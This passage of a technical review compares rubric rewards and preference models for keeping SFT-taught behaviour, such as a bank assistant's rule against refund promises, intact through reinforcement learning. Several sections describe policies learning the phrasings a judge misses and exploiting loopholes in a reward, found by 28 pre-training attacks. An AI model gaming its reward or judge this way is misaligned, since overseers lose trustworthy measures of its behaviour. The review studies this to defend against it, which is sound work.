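Unnecessary criteria do harm because they can outweigh the important ones. In another of their examples, a wrong answer about Australia's capital beats "Canberra" because it meets two criteria about style. On nine sets of answer pairs, the same judge picked the better answer 79.24% of the time with rubrics from their method and 71.07% of the time with rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

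They also planted a plausible but harmful criterion in HealthBench rubrics and asked a model which version of each rubric was better. The model chose correctly 40% of the time when it read the rubrics alone, but 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy them. The bank should therefore test a new criterion on actual answers before adding it to the reward.

However, both methods could discard the criteria that matter most for preventing regression. After successful SFT, nearly every reply avoids refund promises, so the refund rule appears not to distinguish between replies. Hasanbeig and colleagues warn against deleting a criterion for this reason alone, since every attempt may legitimately satisfy a safety requirement. The rule could also fail the test of necessity, because a model that doesn't know the bank's policy may not rate a reply as better when an edit removes a refund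 offer. The bank should exempt its five rules from these filters and apply them only to criteria suggested by a model.

### How much of a penalty survives the judge's errors

For the bank, the most harmful mistake is passing a reply that breaks a rule. Let w be the criterion's share of the reward, e the share of violations that the judge wrongly passes, and f the share of compliant replies that it wrongly fails. A compliant reply earns w(1 − f) on average for this criterion and a violation earns w·e, so breaking the rule costs

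w(1 − e − f)

The refund rule has a weight of 0.4. If the judge never fails a compliant reply and passes 5% of violations, promising a refund lowers the reward by 0.38 on average, which is 95% of the full penalty. If it passes 37% of violations, the average reduction is about 0.25, or 63% of the full penalty.

The difference can decide whether the rule holds. Suppose a promise raises the rest of the reward by 0.3. With the same 2% starting rate and β of 0.1 as before, the formula for the optimal policy gives these results:

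| Violations wrongly passed | Average cost of a promise | Net effect on reward | Replies with a promise at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.9% |
| 37% | 0.25 | +0.05 | 3.2% |

With the lenient judge, training makes refund promises more common than they were after SFT. Raising the rule's weight would help, but it would have to exceed 0.48 for a promise to reduce the overall reward, compared with 0.32 for the stricter judge.

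Raw agreement would hardly reveal the problem. In 1,000 replies from the SFT checkpoint, 20 would contain a promise. The stricter judge would miss one of them and the lenient judge about seven, so they would agree with the staff on 99.9% and 99.3% of replies. Macro-F1 separates them better, at 0.99 and 0.88. The bank could estimate the miss rate to within about 5 or 6 percentage points by writing about 300 replies that break the rule in different ways.

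### Why a good test score may not last

The table assumes that the judge misses promises at random. If it always misses the same phrasing, training favours that phrasing, as in the earlier KL example. The phrasing that the stricter judge misses initially appears in only one reply in a thousand, but at the optimum 2.7% of replies would promise a refund, and the judge would miss 74% of those promises. With the lenient judge, 13.5% of replies would promise one, and the judge would miss 97% of those promises.

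Both judges still score a given reply as accurately as before, but the policy has learned to write the replies that the judge scores wrongly, which were rare in the test set. A preference model that overrates a particular kind of answer has the same weakness.

Benchmark scores for preference models have been a poor guide to training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. RewardBench 2 scores better predict which models are good at picking the best of several sampled answers. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues found that results could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model had scored well.

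The bank would therefore have to keep testing its judge or preference model during training, using staff-marked replies from the current policy.

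## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning erodes fine-tuned behaviour

In theory, reinforcement learning should erode a fine-tuned behaviour if departing from it raises the reward, and otherwise leave it mostly intact. The studies below examine whether reinforcement learning preserves SFT behaviour in practice. None of them compares training on a rubric reward with training on a learned preference model, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, so they can't show which preserves more.

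### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning to teach it to keep to one language, so this wasn't a loss of fine-tuned behaviour.

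For R1 itself, the developers began with SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then ran GRPO with an extra term in the reward:

r_language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 180 of 200 words are in the target language, the term adds 0.9. The developers added it to the other rewards rather than using it as a gate, so a correct answer with 60% of its reasoning in the target language scores 1.6 (leaving the format reward aside), while a wrong answer reasoned entirely in that language scores 1.0. The term therefore matters most when answers are equally correct.

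The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but the developers accepted this because people find the reasoning easier to read. The drop suggests that mixing languages helped the model slightly in getting the right answer, which is the condition under which theory predicts drift.

DeepSeek-AI saw language mixing again in a second round of reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts covered several languages. This round also followed SFT, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that this SFT started from the base model rather than the earlier checkpoint. The mixing is a regression only if it was rarer at the second SFT checkpoint, so a report of mixing during training isn't enough to establish one.

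Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite a more drastic case, in which Zhang and colleagues rewarded small models only for accuracy and the models stopped reasoning consistently in the language of the question. Adding a language reward fixed this without lowering accuracy. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos say nobody had tested whether this fix would work for a language habit learned through SFT.

### Instruction following in reasoning models

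*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems. Each problem had one to three requirements that a program could check, such as using no commas or ending with a fixed phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on only 50.7% of the problems. Reasoning models also scored lower on two general tests of instruction following than the ordinary instruction-tuned models they were compared with.

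It is harder to say how much of this is due to reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues mark seven of the 23 models as trained by SFT only. Those seven met all the requirements on 30% of problems on average, compared with 26% for the other sixteen, but the models in the two groups also differ in size and family. Some of the sixteen also had no SFT behaviour to lose. Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 15.5%.

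Three related models with 1.5 billion parameters come closest to a before-and-after comparison:

| Model | Training | Problems with all requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | SFT on reasoning examples | 17.1% |
| DeepScaleR | The model above, plus reinforcement learning on mathematics | 14.5% |
| L1 | DeepScaleR, plus reinforcement learning that also rewards keeping to a requested length | 19.8% |

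The drop from the first model to the second is 11 problems out of 420, which could easily be chance. The SFT examples had taught the model to reason at length and did not particularly emphasise obeying such requirements, so even a larger drop would have been more a loss of general ability than a behaviour regression.

The study suggests why a reward for correctness might make a model less likely to follow requirements in its prompt. Most of the models solved fewer problems when the prompt included requirements. The accuracy of the SFT-only model in the table fell from 52.9% to 31.7%. If following a requirement makes a correct answer less likely, a reward for correctness alone favours answers that ignore the requirement. However, these figures measure only the effect of adding requirements to the prompt, whether or not the model followed them.

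Fu and colleagues also found that models followed instructions less reliably as their reasoning grew longer, probably because more text separates the instruction from the answer. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved obedience but reduced accuracy. If the bank trained its assistant to reason at length about complicated fee questions, it would have to recheck that the assistant still follows any rules given as instructions at the start of the conversation.

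### The Greek-reasoning experiment

Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured reasoning in Greek, a behaviour that certainly came from SFT. The Qwen base model reasoned in Greek on none of 5,156 Greek questions, but did so on 97.98% of them after SFT. Reasoning counted as Greek if at least 90% of its letters, excluding code and formulas, were Greek.

They then ran the reinforcement learning round whose main results appeared earlier. Before training began, they fixed the reward, the runs and the rules for interpreting the results. The reward could draw on five terms, each decided by a program:

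1. Correctness: the final number matches the reference answer. The program follows Greek conventions, in which 17.500 means seventeen and a half thousand.
2. Language: the reasoning is in the language of the question, or in another language if the prompt asks for it.
3. Format: the answer appears on the requested line.
4. Completion: the model finishes within 1,536 tokens. An unfinished answer gets no credit for correctness.
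5. Obedience: the model follows an explicit instruction about which language to reason in.

These terms are code-checked criteria, so together they amount to a small rubric with no judge.

The training set had 2,000 prompts: 800 problems in Greek, the same 800 in English, and 400 prompts with an instruction such as "reason in English", which sometimes matched the question's language and sometimes contradicted it. Each run graded eight answers per prompt, or 16,000 in total. There was no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective penalized the policy for moving away from the SFT checkpoint.

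#### Testing the reward before using it

A policy that finds a bug in its reward learns to exploit it, and fixing the code afterwards doesn't undo that learning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore tested the reward with 28 attacks before training. The attacks included answers with no reasoning, long Greek filler, lists of numbers that might include the right answer, and English reasoning hidden in code blocks.

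The attacks exposed three loopholes in the draft reward. In one, a fluent Greek passage that calculated nothing received full marks. The final version gave credit for good behaviour only if the reasoning contained an intermediate value that didn't just repeat the answer.

A pilot run revealed a fault that no attack could have found. The training code had not passed the language instruction to the reward function, so the obedience term was always zero, but no error appeared. After that, the program would not start a run with the obedience term if the data contained no instructions, and it checked at the end of the run that the instructions had reached the reward function. The bank could make the same mistake by grading fraud handovers without sending the action log to its judge.

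#### Four runs from one checkpoint

All four runs used the same data in the same order, with the same seed and number of steps. The first rewarded correctness, format and completion. The second added the language term, and the third also added obedience. The fourth gave random rewards.

The run with random rewards was a control, because earlier research had found that such rewards could reproduce most of the improvement that reinforcement learning brings to Qwen models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos decided to withdraw any result that this run matched.

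| Model | Reasons in Greek on Greek questions | Omits the answer line | Puts the answer in the reasoning | Obeys "reason in English" | Obeys "reason in Greek" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 97.98% | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% | 83.7% |
| Random rewards | 98.06% | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% | 83.8% |
| Correctness, format, completion | 98.22% | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% | 84.7% |
| The same, plus language | 98.02% | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% | 84.5% |
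| The same, plus language and obedience | 98.27% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% | 85.7% |

The two columns on obedience use questions in the other language, so the instruction always contradicts the default.

The model kept reasoning in Greek in every run, including the one with no language term in its reward. The largest difference between any two rows is 0.29 percentage points, or about 15 questions, which is too small to rank the rewards.

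One likely reason is that switching to English would not have helped the policy. In a separate test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied only the language of the reasoning, and accuracy changed by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points. DeepSeek's language reward, by contrast, measurably reduced performance. The token limit, if anything, favoured English, since Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times more tokens per word than English.

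The language term made no visible difference, which fits the earlier point that GRPO gets no training signal from a rule that every answer follows. If 98% of answers are in Greek and lapses are independent, only about 15% of groups of eight contain a lapse. At the SFT checkpoint's rate of missing answer lines, about 89% of groups would contain at least one answer without the line, so the format term provided a signal in far more groups.

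The rates of missing lines and leaked answers both fell past the targets set in advance, which were under 10% for missing lines and at most 1.5% for leaks. Because the random run hardly changed either rate, the improvement must have come from the reward.

Obedience to the instruction "reason in English" rose by 9.1 points when it was rewarded. The target was a rise of 15 points, to at least 60%, and because the result fell short, Kirouane and Petrocheilos claim only that the behaviour responds to a reward. Part of the rise may have other causes, because obedience rose by 4 points in the run that rewarded neither language nor obedience.

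In the run with the language term but no obedience term, the rise was only 1.1 points. Constantly rewarding the model for matching the language of the question may have worked against switching when instructed, even though the term rewarded the requested language whenever there was an instruction. The difference between these two runs is small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, the bank should check that a rule about answering in the customer's language doesn't stop the assistant from switching when a customer asks for English.

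#### A measurement error caught by the baseline

When the researchers retested the SFT checkpoint to check their results, only 1.1% of answers lacked the requested line, compared with 24% before, because a default setting had switched off the model's reasoning. If they had tested only the newly trained models with this setting, they would have credited reinforcement learning with an improvement caused by the setting. They discarded the faulty results and repeated the measurements. A held-out check therefore needs identical settings for the SFT checkpoint and the newly trained model, preferably with the SFT checkpoint retested on the same day.

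#### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used one model family, one seed per run and only 2,000 prompts. Full training of a large model over thousands of steps could disturb behaviour that survived here. The runs also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite earlier evidence that LoRA causes less forgetting than training all the weights.

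The measure of Greek reasoning counts letters, so it can't detect reasoning that stays in Greek but becomes harder to follow. The result still shows that reinforcement learning can leave a habit from SFT intact without a KL penalty or a reward for the habit, though developers may need one or both in other cases.

### Why training on a model's own answers may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because the policy learns from its own answers. Among the policies that could solve a new task, it tends to find one with a low KL divergence from the starting model. SFT has no such tendency and can move the model as far as the examples require.

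Suppose the bank wants clearer explanations of fees. It could fine-tune the assistant on new examples written by a copywriter, but if the copywriter forgets the link to the policy page, the assistant learns to leave it out. In reinforcement learning, the existing assistant writes the candidate answers, and 96% of them include the link. Training reinforces the clearest of these answers, most of which also include the link, so the habit largely persists unless answers without a link tend to score higher.

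The Greek study contains a weak illustration. Models that had a second round of SFT on general conversations omitted the answer line 33% to 40% of the time. Models trained only on reasoning examples omitted it 2% to 12% of the time, although the rate reached 41% with an unlucky seed. Reinforcement learning reduced the omissions, but it rewarded the answer line directly.

The argument is about reinforcement learning versus further SFT, and gives no reason to prefer a particular reward. It should apply to both rubrics and preference models, since both score the policy's own answers. A long run can still take the policy far from the SFT checkpoint if the reward keeps rising as the policy moves away from it.

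### When the reward opposes what SFT taught

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) introduced errors into worked solutions to school mathematics problems, such as multiplying instead of dividing. In most versions, the error carried through to later steps. They made 360 corrupted training sets by varying the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on each set and then ran GRPO on the original problems.

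A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct. After SFT, average accuracy was 43.6% with clean examples and 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60% regardless of the share of corrupted examples. The model trained on the worst set solved almost nothing after SFT, but GRPO brought it to within 1.8 points of the model trained on clean examples.

Learning the layout of an answer through SFT helped even when the arithmetic in the examples was wrong. GRPO reached 35.0% without SFT, 69.3% after SFT on eight three-line examples that all had wrong sums, and 60.7% after SFT on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that the model learns the form of an answer from SFT and then the reasoning from reinforcement learning. They also suspect that the full solutions restricted the methods the model tried later.

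This result should worry the bank as much as reassure it. GRPO overcame the bad arithmetic because wrong answers earned less reward. If refund promises earned the bank's model more reward, GRPO could also overcome the rule against them, no matter how many SFT examples obeyed that rule. The study covers one small model and one set of problems, and it mainly measures whether the final answers were right. It does not track a harmless habit that had no effect on the reward.

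Reinforcement learning doesn't always fix problems left by supervised fine-tuning. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on puzzle solutions with a fixed number of backtracks, which are points where the reasoning abandons a wrong path and returns to an earlier step. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, basing 90% of the reward on the correct answer and 10% on the format.

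On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 69.7% accuracy after reinforcement learning when its SFT examples had one backtrack, but only 32.4% when they had three. On sudoku, the same model did best with five. If reinforcement learning had erased the effect of the different SFT examples, the final scores should have been much closer. This suggests that the content of SFT still matters once reinforcement learning begins, though accuracy is only indirect evidence that the backtracking itself persisted.

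In Misra and colleagues' experiment, the model could already find some correct solutions, which GRPO could then reinforce. Reinforcement learning can't easily replace a behaviour if the policy rarely produces anything better. Cai and colleagues saw this in sudoku, where reinforcement learning made no progress without their synthetic examples.

### KL penalties and old data

Developers can also protect SFT behaviour without changing what the reward measures, most commonly by adding a KL penalty. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the penalty's coefficient β was only 0.001. The reference model was the SFT checkpoint for only the first 400 steps, after which the developers began replacing it with the latest policy. Misra and colleagues used β = 0.01, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos used no penalty.

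These settings offer very different protection. Suppose 2% of replies break a rule and breaking it adds 0.01 to the reward. At the optimum of the standard objective, that share would rise to 2.2% with β at 0.1, about 5% at 0.01 and almost 100% at 0.001. Real training usually stops well before the optimum. The three studies also differ in too many other ways to isolate the protective effect of the penalty itself.

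Training computes both the penalty and the reward only on answers to the training prompts. If those prompts included no fraud reports, neither would directly measure a change in how the assistant handles them.

Data replay, which means mixing examples from earlier training into the new run, can cover such cases. The bank could alternate its GRPO updates with a few SFT updates on the old fraud conversations. The SFT loss pushes the model towards the taught answer even if it already follows the rule every time, whereas a GRPO criterion has no effect until a sampled answer breaks the rule. Ouyang and colleagues also replayed pretraining data, but this protected general ability more than the behaviour taught by SFT.

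Kirouane and Petrocheilos included 5,211 English examples in their Greek SFT data for the same purpose. The Qwen model averaged 85.1% on five English benchmarks before SFT and 85.2% after it. This is consistent with replay working, but LoRA may explain part of the result.

A small amount of suitable data can make a difference. The extra answer-line examples for their Gpt-OSS model, mentioned earlier, added only 2% to its SFT data but cut the rate of missing answer lines on Greek questions from 70% to 26%. However, including a behaviour in the training data doesn't guarantee that every model will preserve it. Their SFT paired each Greek problem with its English original, partly so that the models would still reason in English on request. When asked to do so on Greek questions, the Gpt-OSS model reasoned in English 62.5% of the time and Qwen 44.8%, but neither of the two Nemotron models ever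 did.

Replay can also hold back an improvement, because the old fraud conversations contain the old style of explanation and the model learns to reproduce it along with the handover. The bank should choose examples whose whole answer it wants to keep, or rewrite the parts it wants to change.

Going further than replay, DeepSeek-AI generated new reasoning examples after the first reinforcement learning stage and combined them with other data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that the company then fine-tuned the base model from scratch on this data. This discards unwanted changes in the weights, but the model relearns any unwanted behaviour that appears in the new examples. The new data must also include examples of every habit that the developer wants to keep.

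### Distillation and rubric-guided self-distillation

Another safeguard is distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher token by token. When the student writes the answers, training corrects the mistakes it actually makes. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines that this form of distillation can reproduce a policy trained by reinforcement learning in about 7 to 10 times fewer steps, because the teacher provides guidance at every token while a reward gives only one number per answer.

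The bank could preserve behaviour by distilling from its frozen SFT checkpoint. This is closely related to a KL penalty, but the bank can choose where to apply distillation. For example, it could distil only on fraud reports and let the reward improve the explanations of fees.

Rezaei and colleagues use a rubric to create the teacher. They make two copies of the same model. The frozen teacher sees the question and its rubric, while the student sees only the question. Each training step works as follows:

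1. The student writes an answer.
2. At each token, the teacher calculates which tokens it would consider likely next, given the rubric and what the student has written so far.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

No judge grades the answer. The rubric affects training only by changing what the teacher would write.

The method depends on the model already being able to follow a rubric in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B satisfied 33% of a set of medical rubrics without seeing them and 78% with the rubric in its prompt. Across four models, the trained student recovered only about 20% of the gap between these two conditions on medical questions and 11% on scientific ones.

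Self-distillation matched GRPO when GRPO used a small judge, GPT-4o-mini. It raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 percentage points and science scores by 4.9, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. It also generated one answer per prompt instead of 16 in each pass through the data, and avoided about a million judge calls in the medical run. But with a stronger judge, GRPO did better on science, scoring 39.2% compared with 35.9% for self-distillation. Most of these results come from single runs.

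Rezaei and colleagues also measured qualities that the rubric didn't fully control. They used a language model to extract and check the medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers:

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% | 4.8 |
| After GRPO with a judge | 38.4 | 45.1% | 17.3 |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% | 9.1 |

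The last column multiplies the first two. The language model that checked the claims may have made mistakes, but it checked all three models the same way. Training with a rubric made the answers less reliable than those of the starting model, even though their rubric scores rose. This shows that a rubric reward can damage a quality that its criteria don't adequately measure. It isn't a regression in the narrow sense, because nobody had separately established what SFT taught this model about accuracy.

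Self-distillation did less damage, perhaps because the teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model. In parts of an answer where the rubric didn't change what the teacher would write, training didn't push the student to change either. The bank could give its SFT checkpoint the five rules and use it as the teacher. This should preserve habits such as a kind tone, provided the rules don't make the teacher's answers curt.

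This protection is incomplete for reasoning models because the teacher never directly corrects their reasoning. Rezaei and colleagues exclude the reasoning from the loss, since a teacher given the rubric may produce reasoning that refers to it. The exclusion improved scores by 2 to 4 points, but developers would need another safeguard for a habit such as reasoning in Greek.

### What a rubric adds to these safeguards

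A KL penalty, replay and distillation from the SFT checkpoint all pull the policy back towards its SFT behaviour, including its faults. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had kept Qwen very close to its SFT checkpoint, it would have continued to omit about a quarter of its answer lines. The rubric's format criterion almost eliminated these omissions. The clearest benefit of a rubric in these experiments is therefore improving behaviour that SFT taught poorly.

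There is less evidence that a rubric prevents erosion. The language criterion made no measurable difference to reasoning in Greek, but the model also kept reasoning in Greek without it, so the experiment couldn't show whether the criterion would have stopped a decline. Zhang and colleagues' result is more encouraging because their language reward repaired a decline, although the behaviour hadn't come from SFT.

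For the bank, the other safeguards help most where a rubric is weakest. Fraud reports are rare, so replaying old examples is safer than waiting for the policy to make a mistake that the rubric can penalise. No rubric criterion measures kindness reliably, so the bank would need a KL penalty or distillation from the SFT checkpoint to protect it.

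## Training the same model on rubrics and on preference models

Two studies come close to a direct comparison of the two rewards, in which only the reward differs between runs. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues trained copies of one model on checklists and on two public preference models. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with a preference model they trained themselves. Gunjal and colleagues and He and colleagues also varied the reward, as did *RUBAS*, but none of these three studies included a learned preference model.

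Such comparisons can mislead if the preference model is small or outdated, since it may do worse than a strong judge for that reason alone. The final test can also skew the result, because grading with a rubric favours the model trained on rubrics, and having a judge pick the better answer favours the model trained on preferences. To test whether reinforcement learning preserves fine-tuned behaviour, a comparison has to start from an SFT checkpoint and measure its behaviour before and after training.

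| Study | Starting model | Training | Judge | Alternatives to the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Direct preference optimisation on chatbot requests | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Two preference models; the same judge without a checklist |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | An 8B preference model |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO on medical and science prompts | GPT-4o-mini | The judge's overall rating |
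| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | Reinforcement learning on prompts written by people | A fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick | None, only other ways of adding up the criteria |
| *RUBAS* | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, GLM-4.7-Flash | GRPO on 2,353 agent tasks | Mostly programs | A safety classifier; simple rules |

### Checklists against two preference models

Viswanathan and colleagues applied every reward to the same pairs of answers. The starting model wrote each pair in response to a request from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers used the reward to choose the better answer in each pair, then trained the model on the 40% of pairs in which the answers differed most.

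They then ran five benchmarks. IFEval uses programs to check exact instructions, and the table shows the share of its 541 prompts for which the model followed every instruction. The FollowBench score is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint in the request, while InFoBench counts the individual requirements met. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between the model's answer and one from a version of GPT-4.

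| Reward | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork preference model, 27B | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM preference model, 8B | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

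Training on checklists raised four scores and left IFEval unchanged. Training on either preference model, Skywork or ArmoRM, lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench. But training on Skywork gave the highest scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and ArmoRM also beat checklists on AlpacaEval. Correcting for answer length cuts Skywork's AlpacaEval lead over checklists from 8.6 points to 4.4, so longer answers may explain about half of that lead.

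Each reward therefore did best on the tests most similar to it. A developer who wants a generally pleasing assistant could reasonably choose Skywork on these results. The bank cares more about whether its assistant follows explicit rules, and the preference models made this somewhat worse. Skywork's drop on IFEval amounts to about 24 prompts.

Much of that fall seems to come from small formatting errors. IFEval also has a looser score, where the programs tidy each answer slightly before checking it. On that score the Skywork-trained model gets 75.8%, just above the starting model's 75.0%. The fall still matters to a company whose software needs answers in the exact format.

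On FollowBench, training on Skywork lowered the model's compliance with content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation as well, from 60.0% to 52.8%. Compliance with format constraints rose slightly, from 60.0% to 62.7%. Training with checklists instead raised content compliance to 66.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists encourage a model to attend to the whole instruction, whereas other rewards let it attend to only part.

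The preference models weren't weak for their time. Skywork ranked fourth on the original RewardBench in July 2025, although ArmoRM ranked only 24th. The judge, at 72 billion parameters, was much larger than either. But its size can't by itself explain the advantage of checklists, because the same judge without a checklist did worse than the checklist run on all five benchmarks and lowered the IFEval score by 3.6 points.

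When a model wrote the checklists directly from the instruction, instead of from examples of how answers fail, the same training lowered the IFEval score to 69.5%, slightly worse than ArmoRM's result. A developer who writes poor criteria may therefore lose as much instruction-following ability as one who uses a preference model.

One of the paper's examples shows how a preference model can disturb behaviour that was already fine. A user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", and the model wrote two good ones about a forest. The preference model, Skywork, scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. A large gap between two acceptable answers teaches the model to avoid one of them.

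Checklists drawn from the user's request are weak at judging safety. On RewardBench's safety questions, they identified the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues caution that their method is no substitute for safety training. Such checklists can also miss the bank's refund rule.

This comparison bears on preservation because the starting model could already follow instructions, and the researchers measured that ability before and after training on each reward. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been through full post-training, not just SFT, and the benchmarks test general instruction following, not a specific behaviour that someone had deliberately taught. The researchers also found moderate variation between their models on IFEval and warn against reading much into small differences. The comparison is still the closest to the bank's problem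 among the studies reviewed here.

The training method also limits the experiment. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs chosen in advance, so the model never searches for answers that the reward overrates. A long GRPO run might damage instruction following more under either reward. When the researchers instead gave the same model more SFT, using answers from the 72-billion-parameter model, its IFEval score fell to 64.1% and its Arena-Hard score to 32.6%, lower than after training on any of the rewards.

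### Errors among the best answers

Skywork ranked answers on RewardBench more accurately than the checklists did, but training with it produced a model that followed instructions less well. A theory from Zhang and colleagues could explain such mismatches. They argue that a reward's mistakes matter mainly among the answers it ranks highest.

They start from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They place the starting model's answers to a prompt on a scale from 0 to 1 by true quality, so an answer at 0.9 is better than 90% of them. A flawed reward reshuffles this scale, moving an answer of true quality q to position f(q). The chance that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the starting model is then

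W = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here u is an answer's position in the reward's ranking, and f⁻¹(u) is that answer's true quality. The factor e^(u/β) sets how much each position counts. With β at 0.1, an answer at the top counts about 22,000 times as much as one at the bottom.

Putting different rewards into the formula, again with β at 0.1, shows how lopsided the effect is:

| Reward | Chance of beating the starting model |
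|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 90.0% |
| Ranks the worse half in reverse order | 89.8% |
| Ranks the better half in reverse order | 59.5% |

All three policies have the same average reward and the same KL divergence from the starting model, so a developer tracking only those two numbers would miss the fault. Average accuracy also wouldn't reveal it, because reversing either half makes the same number of comparisons wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly comes close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance from the starting model.

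A preference model that gives its highest scores to answers promising refunds makes the damaging kind of mistake. Rubrics are more likely to give many good answers the same score, and a policy can't learn to turn a very good answer into an excellent one if both earn full marks. Zhang and colleagues regard such ties as the main weakness of simple rubrics. The theorem doesn't cover them, because it assumes that the reward spreads answers evenly over the scale.

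This creates some tension between improvement and preservation, because under GRPO the same ties leave finished behaviour unchanged. The bank should add a tie-breaking criterion only when it cares about the difference between the tied responses.

### A preference model that learned from the same labeller

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by revising rubrics until they could separate very good answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers use it to score a pool of answers from stronger models, and GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to capture what distinguishes them. In one case, two answers about a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes both scored 18 out of 20. After GPT-4.1 added criteria, including one requiring urgent imaging, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

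For the medical prompts, the researchers also trained three versions of a preference model, each starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the preference model learned to predict those choices. One version used answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model later trained with GRPO, another used answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third used both sets. Every GRPO run sampled 16 answers per prompt with β set to 0.01.

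The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to the one from Qwen3-8B, a fully trained model of the same size.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric revised on one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric revised on four such pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Rubric revised on four pairs from 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1% |
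| Preference model, the base model's answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Preference model, Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Preference model, both sets | 30.7% | 30.3% |

The first rubric, which most resembles what a developer would get by asking a model for criteria, lost to the simplest preference model by 5.1 points in win rate and roughly tied with it on HealthBench. Rubrics beat every preference model on both measures only after several revisions, so a developer who reads only that rubrics won could easily underestimate the work involved.

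The win rates are fairer than they might appear. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the preference data and judged the results, so both rewards reflected the judge's preferences. In other respects the rubric had the advantage. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers against criteria that GPT-4.1 had refined using responses from stronger models, while the preference model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on at most 10,000 pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2, the leading preference model in the tests on fixed answers, was trained on 26 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues accept that preference models generalise better with more data, but argue that specialised fields like medicine rarely have enough.

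HealthBench also favours the rubric arm because it is scored with rubrics, but it is a useful check on the preference models. Adding Gemini's answers to the training data raised the win rate by 3.9 points without improving the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward had picked up superficial features that GPT-4.1 rated highly.

The theory only partly fits the results. The first rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3% of pairs of strong answers, with ties counted as wrong. Revising the rubric on four Gemini pairs raised agreement to 49.2%. Revising it on the more varied pairs raised agreement only to 47.9%, yet produced the better policy. Accuracy among the best answers evidently matters, but something else must have contributed to the last improvement, unless it was chance.

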